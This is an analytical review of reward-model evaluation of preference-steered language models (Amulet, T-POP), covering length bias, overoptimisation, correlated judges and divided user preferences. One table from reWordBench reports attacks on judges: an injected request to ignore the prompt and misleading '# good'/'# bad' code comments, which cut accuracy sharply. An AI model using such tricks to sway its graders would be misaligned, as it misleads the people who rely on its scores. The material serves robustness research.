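Here $\pi_t$ is Amulet's output distribution after $t$ steps, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model's distribution for the question alone, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a request for creativity raises the probability of the word "moonlit" from 0.01 to 0.04. The logarithm of the ratio 0.04/0.01 is about 1.39, so with $\alpha$ set to 2, as in the study, the word starts with a bonus of about 2.8. Words that the request makes less likely get a penalty. Amulet adds up these bonuses and penalties over the steps, while a second term discourages it from moving too far from its starting distribution.

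Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet with 0 to 100 steps. Scores rose sharply over the first 20 steps, peaked between 40 and 80 in most runs, and then declined. The researchers suggest that Amulet had begun to overfit its formula, which only approximates the user's real preference.

This is overoptimisation of Amulet's own proxy. Amulet doesn't use ArmoRM's scores while generating answers, so it can't exploit the reward model directly as a training algorithm can. ArmoRM's scores fell too, which is mild evidence in favour of the metric, because they would have kept rising if ArmoRM simply rewarded stronger adjustment. But people didn't rate the answers at different numbers of steps, so they might have preferred answers from well before the peak in ArmoRM's scores.

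### What the printed answers look like

The paper prints several answers from Llama-3.1-8B but gives no scores for individual examples. Zhang and colleagues included only concise, verbose and sycophantic answers, because they considered qualities such as creativity too subjective for readers to judge from a few cases. The paper therefore has no example of a creative answer, although Amulet won more settings on "creative" than on any of the other three main preferences.

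In the verbose example, a user asks how to avoid travel scams and protect personal information abroad. The Base answer gives two complete tips, on researching the destination and checking the passport, before the token limit cuts it off. Amulet's answer calls travellers "peripatetic individuals" and uses a non-word, "unwavelmable", to describe the task of protecting their information. It reaches the token limit without offering any advice.

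Amulet's answer is wordy, so in one sense it follows the instruction best. But the user also asked a question, and an answer that meets the restrictions but neglects the goal should get about a 3 under UltraFeedback's rubric. Amulet averaged 0.41 in this setting, compared with 0.31 for Base and 0.36 for Linear Alignment. It is unknown whether ArmoRM gave this answer a high score.

The token limit affects the whole test of verbosity. All four answers printed for this question stop in mid-sentence, so none could be much longer than the others. If that was common, the "verbose" scores mostly reflect differences in wording and hardly any in length. The prompting and Linear Alignment answers to this question are also identical, so at least here Linear Alignment's adjustment changed nothing.

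An example of concise answers shows a similar trade-off. A user asks what happens if you give a man enough rope. Linear Alignment's 40-word answer identifies this as an idiom for giving someone the means to cause his own downfall. Amulet's answer is shorter, at 23 words, but worse, because it treats the saying partly as a physical danger, calling it "a serious and potentially life-threatening situation".

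The sycophantic setting has the highest mean in the two main tables. With Llama-3.1-8B on the Personal set, Base scored 0.34, Linear Alignment 0.55, and Amulet 0.69. In the printed example, a user asks for the best mobile phone brand. The Base answer explains that the choice depends on budget and needs, and lists several brands. Amulet's answer addresses the user as an extraordinary individual and praises Samsung's Galaxy phones in superlatives.

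The high score is correct because the prompt asks for flattery, and it is some of the best evidence that the head responds to the stated preference. Flattery does not make an answer about phones more useful, so a head that measured only general quality would be unlikely to double its score. Alternatively, the head may give high scores to enthusiastic language whatever the prompt asks for. Scoring the same flattering answers with "formal" in place of "sycophantic" would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

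In the paper's appendix on limitations, Zhang and colleagues warn that users could amplify harmful requests and that Amulet cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. They add that a simple preference prompt has to produce some improvement by itself, because Amulet works by amplifying that change. They do not discuss the metric, including whether ArmoRM's instruction-following head can judge the eight preferences.

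### Later studies with the same scorer

*CoSteer* (2025), a study of steering large models with the help of small ones, followed earlier work in using ArmoRM to score concise, creative, uplifting and verbose answers. It added human evaluation for another task because automatic metrics have limits. *REAR* (2026) tested Amulet differently, on benchmarks built for customised preferences and role-playing. On one of these, PrefEval, it used a language model's scores for one task and multiple-choice accuracy for another.

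*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. Its method, also called T-POP, learns a user's preference from choices between pairs of answers. In each round it generates one answer that fits its current estimate of the preference and another that should provide new information about it. The user picks one, and a small reward model learns from the choice. After up to 100 rounds, this small model steers the main language model towards the user's preference.

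GPT-4o simulated the user and later judged the answers in the final evaluation with the same prompt template, so T-POP had learned from the preferences of the model that graded it. ArmoRM provided the other set of scores. Across 36 settings (three models, three prompt sets and four preferences), GPT-4o preferred T-POP's answers to Base answers 94.2 per cent of the time on average.

That figure looks less impressive beside the other methods' results. Averaging the printed results over the same 36 settings gives:

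| Method | Mean ArmoRM score | GPT-4o win rate over Base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.35 | – |
| Prompting | 0.37 | 88.6% |
| Beam search | 0.38 | 88.1% |
| Linear Alignment | 0.42 | 92.2% |
| Amulet | 0.45 | 89.5% |
| T-POP | 0.52 | 94.2% |

ArmoRM and GPT-4o both ranked T-POP first, but their results differed for the other methods. ArmoRM scored prompting barely above Base, while GPT-4o chose the prompted answers almost nine times out of ten. GPT-4o also ranked Linear Alignment above Amulet, whereas ArmoRM ranked Amulet higher.

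Some of this conflict may come from comparing averages with win rates. Prompting may improve nearly every answer slightly, while Amulet may improve some answers greatly and make others worse. A per-prompt win rate from ArmoRM's scores would test this explanation, but neither paper reports one. The two columns may also be based on different answers, because the ArmoRM means for the older methods match those in Zhang and colleagues' paper almost exactly and were probably copied from it.

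GPT-4o also judged Qwen2-7B's verbose answers differently here. On the Personal set, it preferred Amulet's answers to Base answers 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for prompting and 100 per cent for Linear Alignment. Both GPT-4o and ArmoRM ranked Amulet as the weakest method, although GPT-4o still favoured it over Base. Qu and colleagues had told GPT-4o to judge only the stated preference and ignore general quality, without the warning against unnecessary detail. This change in instructions may have brought GPT-4o's judgements closer to ArmoRM's scores.

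Qu and colleagues recognised that using GPT-4o as both user and judge could bias the results, and brought in two more LLM judges for one setting, Llama-3.1-8B asked to be concise on the Personal set:

| Judge | Prompting | Beam search | Linear Alignment | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, win rate over Base | 97.0% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, win rate over Base | 73.4% | 75.9% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
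| Qwen3-235B, win rate over Base | 81.4% | 72.4% | 83.2% | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| ArmoRM, mean score | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o's win rates hardly distinguish the five methods. The other two judges, like ArmoRM, rate prompting and beam search clearly below Amulet and T-POP. This agreement is encouraging evidence for ArmoRM's scores, at least on conciseness, which is one of the easier preferences to judge.

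Another of their experiments is more worrying. Qu and colleagues reversed some of the simulated user's 100 choices at random before T-POP learned from them. The score without reversals matches their result for concise answers from Llama-3.1-8B on the Personal set, so they probably used the same setting here:

| Choices reversed | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 |
| 37 | 0.649 |
| 49 | 0.610 |
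| 68 | 0.553 |
| 89 | 0.493 |
| Small reward model left untrained | 0.451 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that T-POP tolerates moderate noise. But when 49 of 100 choices are reversed at random, the feedback contains almost no information about whether the user wants concise answers, so T-POP should do little better than the untrained version. Instead, its ArmoRM score for conciseness was 0.610, more than three quarters of the way from the untrained score to the score with accurate feedback. With 89 choices reversed, the feedback mostly favored less concise answers, yet the score was still higher than without training.

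The paper does not explain this. Training on any feedback may push answers towards some quality that ArmoRM scores highly, or the untrained version may have been unusually poor for another reason. In either case, T-POP learning what the user wanted cannot explain most of the rise in ArmoRM's score in this experiment.

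## Why a score can rise when instruction following does not

The T-POP experiment with reversed choices can't show what raised the ArmoRM score, but other studies have measured several ways a reward score can rise while instruction following stays the same or gets worse. The best documented is that reward models give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers.

### Length and formatting

Raters often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason. An informative answer, for example, may be both longer and better than an uninformative one (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). A reward model trained on such ratings can treat length itself as a sign of quality, and will then overrate an answer whose extra words add nothing.

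*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which made the sentence wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

For the chat part of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues used 183 factual prompts. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each and a version with factual errors, and people checked both. GPT-4o then produced three styles of every answer: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold type. The correct answers averaged 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these three styles. Comparing every style of the correct answer with every style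 of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The accuracy of five reward models, where guessing earns 50 per cent, was:

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 86.2 | 75.4 | 52.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 91.1 | 78.5 | 43.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 93.3 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
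| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 |

When the wrong answer was more elaborate, FsfairX scored it higher than the right one 81 per cent of the time. ArmoRM is not in the results, but its backbone started from FsfairX's parameters, so it may well have the same bias. The verbosity penalty may reduce this bias in ArmoRM's gated score, but not in the raw score from its instruction-following head.

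A reward model with a separate output for correctness may still fail to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues plotted the Nemotron model's correctness scores against its verbosity scores. Correct and incorrect answers separated clearly only on safety prompts, and they overlapped heavily on mathematics and code.

RM-Bench tests factual correctness rather than instruction following, and its results date from 2024. The detailed wrong answers in its chat set were about 15 per cent longer than the detailed correct ones, so even comparisons between answers in the same style slightly favoured the wrong answer. None of this explains a fall from 72 per cent to 19 per cent.

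An evaluator can check for a bias toward longer answers by splitting the results according to which model wrote the longer answer. If model A wins 70 per cent of prompts when its answer is longer and 40 per cent when it is shorter, length is probably affecting the score, although A may also follow instructions better when it writes more.

### Adjusting for length

One remedy is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that an LLM judge preferred the answers selected by their new reward model to those selected by an ordinary one. To check whether length explained this result, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, which left between 100 and 250 pairs in each setting.

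Their model still won 58 and 57 per cent of comparisons in two best-of-64 settings, and 52 per cent in a third setting, where the reward models had chosen training data. The margin of error is about 6 points with 250 pairs and about 10 with 100, so the 52 per cent is compatible with no difference. Each setting started with about 3,000 prompts, but matching discarded most of the data, and the remaining pairs may not be typical.

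Regression uses all the prompts. The evaluator fits a straight line to the score differences:

$$d_i = a + b\,\ell_i + e_i$$

Here $d_i$ is A's score minus B's on prompt $i$, $\ell_i$ is A's length minus B's in words, and $e_i$ is the residual. The slope $b$ estimates how much the score difference changes with each extra word, and $a$ estimates A's lead at equal length. Suppose A leads by 0.020 on average and writes 100 words more, and the slope is 0.00015 per word. Length then accounts for 0.015 of the lead, leaving 0.005. The evaluator can add terms for headings and bullet points in the same way. If A's answer is longer on every prompt, however, $a$ is an extrapolation, because the data include no pair of answers of equal length.

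Matching and regression both fail when the user has asked for a particular length. If the user wants a concise answer and A's is 40 words shorter, being shorter is part of A's success. Matching removes the prompts where A did best, and regression attributes the gain to $b$ and subtracts it. The same happens when the user asks for a verbose answer, or with formatting when the user wants a table.

For these requests, it is better to count the words directly and use the reward score to check that the answer is still useful. Creative requests are harder because the user did not ask for a long answer, but a good story may need the space. The team with the 1,000 creative prompts should report the result both with and without the adjustment. If A leads only without it, the team needs to read some of the longer answers before deciding which result is right.

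### Small changes in wording

Reward models can also change their verdicts when the meaning stays the same. Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or changing the format, and measured how often seven reward models and three LLM judges still picked the better response. ArmoRM was not among them. Two other 8B reward models based on Llama had these accuracies, in per cent, before and after each change:

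| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91 → 92 | 87 → 86 |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 |
| The better response added above the prompt, with a request to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 |
| Answer formats swapped between right and wrong mathematics | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 |
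| "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of wrong code | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 |

The mathematics result shows that a reward model can rely on features that merely accompany correct answers. In RewardBench, every correct mathematics solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the formats lowered Skywork's accuracy by more than 20 points, so some of that accuracy evidently came from the box. URM's accuracy fell by only 7 points, so models differ in which accidental features they rely on.

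Because of these differences, the reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same tests to compare training methods on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

Some of the measured drop may come from flaws in the altered text. A paraphrase can blur a real difference between two responses, and Wu and colleagues don't guarantee that the more natural changes preserve meaning exactly. This explanation does not apply to the comments in the code, which don't affect what a program does.

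The main danger in comparing models is that only one version has a habit that raises its score. If version A has started to open every answer with a heading, and ArmoRM gives higher scores to answers with headings, A gains on every prompt. An evaluator can test for this by paraphrasing both models' answers and scoring them again. If A's lead falls from 0.020 to 0.005, most of it depended on the exact wording. The test works for questions about facts or procedures but not for judging creativity, because a flat paraphrase removes it.

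Training can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues added a term to the regression loss that penalises a reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

$$L = \big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, which ArmoRM as released does not include. On Chat Hard, the penalty reduced the average drop in accuracy from all the changes from 16.6 points to 8.7. Accuracy fell from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent on the original pairs but rose from 54.1 to 57.7 per cent on the altered pairs.

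### Selecting on noise

A score can also rise when the reward model has no bias towards a particular style. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of $s$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 16 scores will be about $1.77s$ above average. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring response therefore gets a higher score without getting a better response.

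The effect grows slowly with the number of responses. It is $0.56s$ for two, $2.34s$ for 64 and $3.24s$ for 1,000.

Usually the responses do differ in quality. Let $q$ be the standard deviation of their true quality, measured on the same scale as the score. If quality and error are independent and both normal, the best of 16 has these expected gains:

$$\text{gain in score} = 1.77\sqrt{q^2 + s^2}, \qquad \text{gain in quality} = \frac{q^2}{q^2 + s^2} \times \text{gain in score}$$

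Gao and colleagues show that the fraction of a score gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If quality and error vary equally, half the gain is real. If the standard deviation of quality is half that of the error, only a fifth of the gain is real.

Using more prompts does not help. With $s = 0.05$ and 16 equally good responses per prompt, the average score rises by about 0.09 whether there are 100 prompts or 10,000, because for each prompt the developer selects the response with the most favorable scoring error. Rescoring the same responses with the same reward model does not help either.

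Choosing among 16 versions of a whole system inflates the score much less. Each version's average over 1,000 prompts has a random error of only $0.05/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.0016, so picking the best of 16 equally good versions raises the score by about 0.003. Testing the winner on new prompts removes this increase, but it does not remove a consistent bias, such as higher scores for responses with headings, because that bias helps the same version on the new prompts too.

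### One reward model for steering and grading

The same problem arises whenever a study steers a system with a reward model and then reports that reward model's score as the result. The score is good evidence that steering led the system to responses the reward model rates highly, but poor evidence that users would prefer those responses.

In *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) mostly used different measures to guide their search and to evaluate its results. Their program tries different ways of deleting or blurring private details in a text, guided by ArmoRM's scores. They judged the final texts with a classifier that checks whether the private facts can still be inferred, word overlap with human rewrites, and a language model's estimate of how natural the text is. If the search exploited a weakness in ArmoRM, these measures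 would have a fair chance of revealing it.

The paper also tests the privacy classifier as the guide, alone and together with ArmoRM. In those runs, the privacy score partly measures how well the search satisfied the classifier. The paper reports a privacy score of 93.02 per cent for the method. Its experimental section names ArmoRM as the guide, but its introduction describes a reward that includes privacy scores from such a classifier, so it is unclear how independent that figure is.

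*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is about steering a language model as it writes. The paper reports that its method raised the average reward, and that GPT-4 judged the method's answers at least as good as the alternatives in more than 66 per cent of comparisons on average. The GPT-4 verdicts are the more useful evidence, but the percentage counts ties as successes, so two equally good systems that tied on 32 per cent of prompts would each reach 66 per cent. The team also found that existing steering methods showed reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the text gets worse, and reduced it by capping the reward.

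A subtler design uses some of ArmoRM's heads to steer and others to evaluate. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, tested training methods on a benchmark from earlier work that is based on ArmoRM's objectives. They report that their method does better than others on objectives not used in training.

Suppose two reward model heads supply the training preferences, and those two plus three others grade the trained model. Better scores on the three heads not used in training rule out the narrowest explanation, that the model learned to exploit errors peculiar to the two training heads. They also show that training didn't improve two objectives at the expense of the other three.

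They do not rule out errors that the heads share. All the heads use the same backbone numbers. If training changes those numbers by $\Delta f$, an unseen head with weights $w_j$ changes by

$$\Delta r_j = w_j \cdot \Delta f,$$

so any head whose weights point in a similar direction will rise as well. For example, if the backbone represents confident prose in much the same way as truthful prose, a model that learns to sound confident could gain on truthfulness, honesty and instruction following together. Longer answers could produce the same pattern, since most of the heads are correlated with verbosity. Three unseen heads of one network are therefore much weaker evidence than one judge with a different backbone and different raters.

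### Overoptimisation

Random error reduces the benefit of selecting by score, but true quality never falls in the simple model above. In practice, strong optimisation against a reward model can lower true quality, much as too many steps lowered Amulet's scores.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the effect. The experiments would have required many human judgements, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

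They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the optimised model gives every response the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N it has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N - 1}{N}$$

This gives 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores closely followed two curves:

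$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses the whole gain by twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to best-of-1,000, then tested it at best-of-60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

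Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model acted much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

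Gao and colleagues think the decline mainly comes from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with recent models and asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from real chat users, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

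$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation cannot be expected to help and may do harm. Extra data raises the limit slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 35 per cent.

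Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing from a series of normally distributed values with imperfect information. In their theory, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality. For best-of-16, this limit is $1.92\sigma$, close to the $1.77\sigma$ that an error-free judge would achieve.

These curves matter to the team comparing two finished models only if someone used ArmoRM to train or steer one of them. If so, that model may have become worse at following instructions while its ArmoRM score kept rising.

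### What a second judge can detect

A common reply is that developers can detect the problem with a second reward model that is kept out of the optimisation. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the second model's score falls, the developer knows to stop. The gold model serves this purpose in both sets of experiments, as did the second reward model in *Llama 2*.

The reply is sound if the two judges make independent errors. Suppose again that a developer keeps the best of 16 equally good responses, and that both judges have random errors with standard deviation $s$. If the errors are normal and have a correlation of $\rho$, the second judge's score rises by

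$$\rho \times 1.77s.$$

Quality has not changed, and with no correlation the second judge correctly shows no gain. But it shows a gain of $0.88s$ when the correlation is 0.5 and $1.41s$ when it is 0.8.

Reward models that share training data are likely to make correlated errors. If GPT-4 overrated long answers in UltraFeedback, every reward model trained on those ratings can make the same mistake. A shared base model could also cause correlated errors. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real use because reward models may be substantially correlated. They also note that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want. If the gold model shares the proxy's bias toward long answers, optimisation can exploit that bias without lowering the gold score.

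Correlated errors can hide overoptimisation as well as noise. The next table models the real gain with the best-of-N curve, using invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The second judge shares enough of the proxy's faults to miss half of the harm, so its $\beta$ is 0.25.

| Responses per prompt | Real gain | Gain according to the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
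| 64 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | −0.52 | 0.95 |

The real gain peaks at about six responses. A developer who trusts the second judge will stop at 148 responses, where the real gain has fallen back to zero. On this curve, the score from a judge that detects only half the harm always peaks where the real gain returns to zero.

If the second judge's score falls, that is therefore strong evidence of overoptimisation, but if both scores rise, that is only weak evidence of improvement. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than it seems to. *Helping or Herding?* found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. In RM-Bench, 19 of the 20 best reward models were more accurate when the correct answer had the more elaborate style than when the wrong answer did. A second reward model from that list would almost certainly share this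 bias towards elaborate style.

LLM judges are not necessarily safer. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B is a language model trained to compare responses, and in Wu and colleagues' tests, misleading comments in the code reduced its accuracy from 99 per cent to 42 per cent.

SOLAR, the exception among those 20 models, was more accurate when the wrong answer was the elaborate one. A judge with this opposite bias can be more informative than another good judge with the usual bias. If model A writes longer answers and a judge that tends to favour short ones still scores A's higher, length is unlikely to explain A's lead.

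## Open-ended and personal preferences

Even a reward model with no bias towards length or formatting would need some way to tell what the user wanted. Counting the words settles whether a response meets a word limit, but people can disagree about which of two stories is more creative, and users leave some of their preferences out of the prompt.

### Three kinds of preference

Suppose a user asks for a description of a teapot in under 50 words. Anyone can check whether a response meets this stated preference by counting its words, and the result doesn't depend on who is judging. To score this correctly, a reward model needs the limit and the complete response as input, and its internal representations must encode length precisely enough to distinguish 49 words from 51.

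A user who asks for a creative description states a preference in the prompt, but readers may disagree about what counts as creative. One may enjoy a description written in the teapot's own voice, while another finds the idea tired. To score such a description, the reward model also needs to have learned a standard of creativity from someone's ratings, and an evaluator who relies on its scores accepts those raters' taste. GPT-4 provided the ratings for ArmoRM's instruction-following head. Most of the preferences in the Amulet study, such as "uplifting" and "pleasant", are also open to interpretation.

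Suppose two users type only "Describe this teapot". One wants plain facts for a shop listing and the other enjoys a playful tone, but neither says so. Because the prompts are identical, a reward model can reflect both preferences only if it has information about each user, such as past choices between responses, a profile or writing samples. ArmoRM has no separate input for this information.

### The limit when the reward model does not know the user

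Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer the plain description and 40 per cent the playful one. ArmoRM gives each description the same score regardless of who asked for it, so it agrees with 60 per cent of users if it scores the plain one higher and 40 per cent if it scores the playful one higher. Better training cannot raise agreement above 60 per cent, because no single ordering of the two responses satisfies both groups. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since a judge that picks the plain description with probability $q$ agrees on average with a fraction $0.6q + 0.4(1 - q)$ of users, which is never more than 0.6.

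For a set of $n$ pairs, let $p_i$ be the share of users who prefer the first response in pair $i$. The limit is then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1 - p_i).$$

If users split 60/40 on half the pairs and 90/10 on the other half, a judge that has no information about the individual user can agree with users' preferences at most 75 per cent of the time on average.

Evaluators rarely know how users split on a pair, but they can estimate the limit on a reward model's accuracy from how often two raters agree. On a 60/40 pair, two users picked at random agree $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$ per cent of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. If they had split in the same proportion on every pair, that split would have been about 84/16 and the limit 84 per cent. If they had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the limit would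 have been 72.6 per cent. Any other mixture of splits would put the limit between these two figures. Some of the disagreements were probably careless mistakes, but a reward model cannot predict those either.

The same limit affects comparisons between language models. If model A always writes plainly and model B always writes playfully, a reward model that scores plain writing slightly higher could favour A on every prompt in a set of 1,000, even if 40 per cent of users would choose B.

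### What averaging does to minority tastes

When a developer trains a Bradley-Terry model on the pooled choices of these users, the loss is lowest when the plain description leads by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

The minority narrows the plain description's lead but doesn't change the order, so a developer who uses the model to pick the best response will get the plain description every time.

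Ratings can lead to a different result because they record how strongly people feel. In this invented example, the minority cares much more than the majority:

| | Plain description | Playful description |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the 60 per cent | 4 | 3 |
| Rating from the 40 per cent | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2.8 | 3.8 |

A regression model trained on these ratings would score the playful description higher, although most users prefer the plain one. This is because it predicts users' average satisfaction, whereas a Bradley-Terry model's scores depend on how many people prefer each description. Averaging makes sense only if a rating of 4 means much the same to everyone.

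Average accuracy can also hide how poorly a reward model predicts some users' preferences. A figure of 60 per cent might mean that the model agrees with every user on six pairs out of ten, or that it always agrees with 60 per cent of users and never with the rest. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by calculating accuracy for each user or group.

The best evidence on how much people differ comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. Before the conversations, participants used a slider, recorded from 0 to 100, to rate how important various qualities were in a language model. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 and standard deviations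 of 14 to 16.

Participants agreed much less about subjective qualities such as creativity, diversity and values. Their ratings of how important it is for a model to reflect their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26 and an almost normal distribution. With that spread, only about 30 per cent of participants fall within 10 points of the average, so a reward model that gave values the average weight would suit few of them.

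These answers show how much people care about each quality, not which responses they prefer. Participants wrote their own prompts, so PRISM provides little evidence of how often two people would choose differently between the same responses. The sample consists of English-speaking crowdworkers who are disproportionately White, Western and educated, so people in general may disagree more.

After each conversation, participants explained their choice by rating the same qualities as in the survey, and the two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have interfered. Even so, an evaluator who asks users once what they value may not be able to predict what they will choose. Some groups raised certain topics more often than others, but people of many backgrounds wrote about every topic, so the subject of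 a prompt is a weak clue to who wrote it.

### Tests on subjective writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on open-ended terms such as "creative". It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs covering poetry, fiction, scripts, advertising and other kinds of writing. One task is to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator that now serves as a cupboard.

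Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every task. Automatic screening removed about 15 per cent of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative writing fit for publication. The team kept a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the answers' scores differed by at least a point.

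They then tested seven reward models. Four were conventional ones that output a score, and three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They also tested 14 general language models as judges. Guessing would earn 50 per cent:

| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Conventional reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Conventional reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |
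| AceMath-7B-RM | Conventional reward model | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Conventional reward model | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge, best on English | 68.7 | 62.5 |

The conventional reward models averaged 52.7 per cent and the LLM judges 53.9. Ying and colleagues call both results indistinguishable from chance. That is too strong for RM-Mistral, which scored 62.6 per cent on 1,200 English pairs, far above chance given a margin of error of about 3 points. One of the low scores is also doubtful, because AceMath and the Skywork Gemma model have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, which is probably a copying error.

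The paper's abstract gives 81.8 per cent as the accuracy of generative reward models in general, but this is the best model's score in English. The three generative reward models averaged 67 per cent in English and 62 per cent in Chinese. Reasoning alone does not explain the best model's score. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is the same size and also reasons before its verdict, but it scored 25 points lower in English. OpenAI's o3, one of the LLM judges, reasoned at length and scored 48.1 per cent.

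The English texts that annotators preferred averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap. A preference for long answers should therefore have helped a judge, which makes the scores near 50 per cent look worse and the high scores harder to interpret. The paper does not report how a rule that always picks the longer text would score. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) has since reused 263 of the pairs to test LLM judges, and also treats length as controlled.

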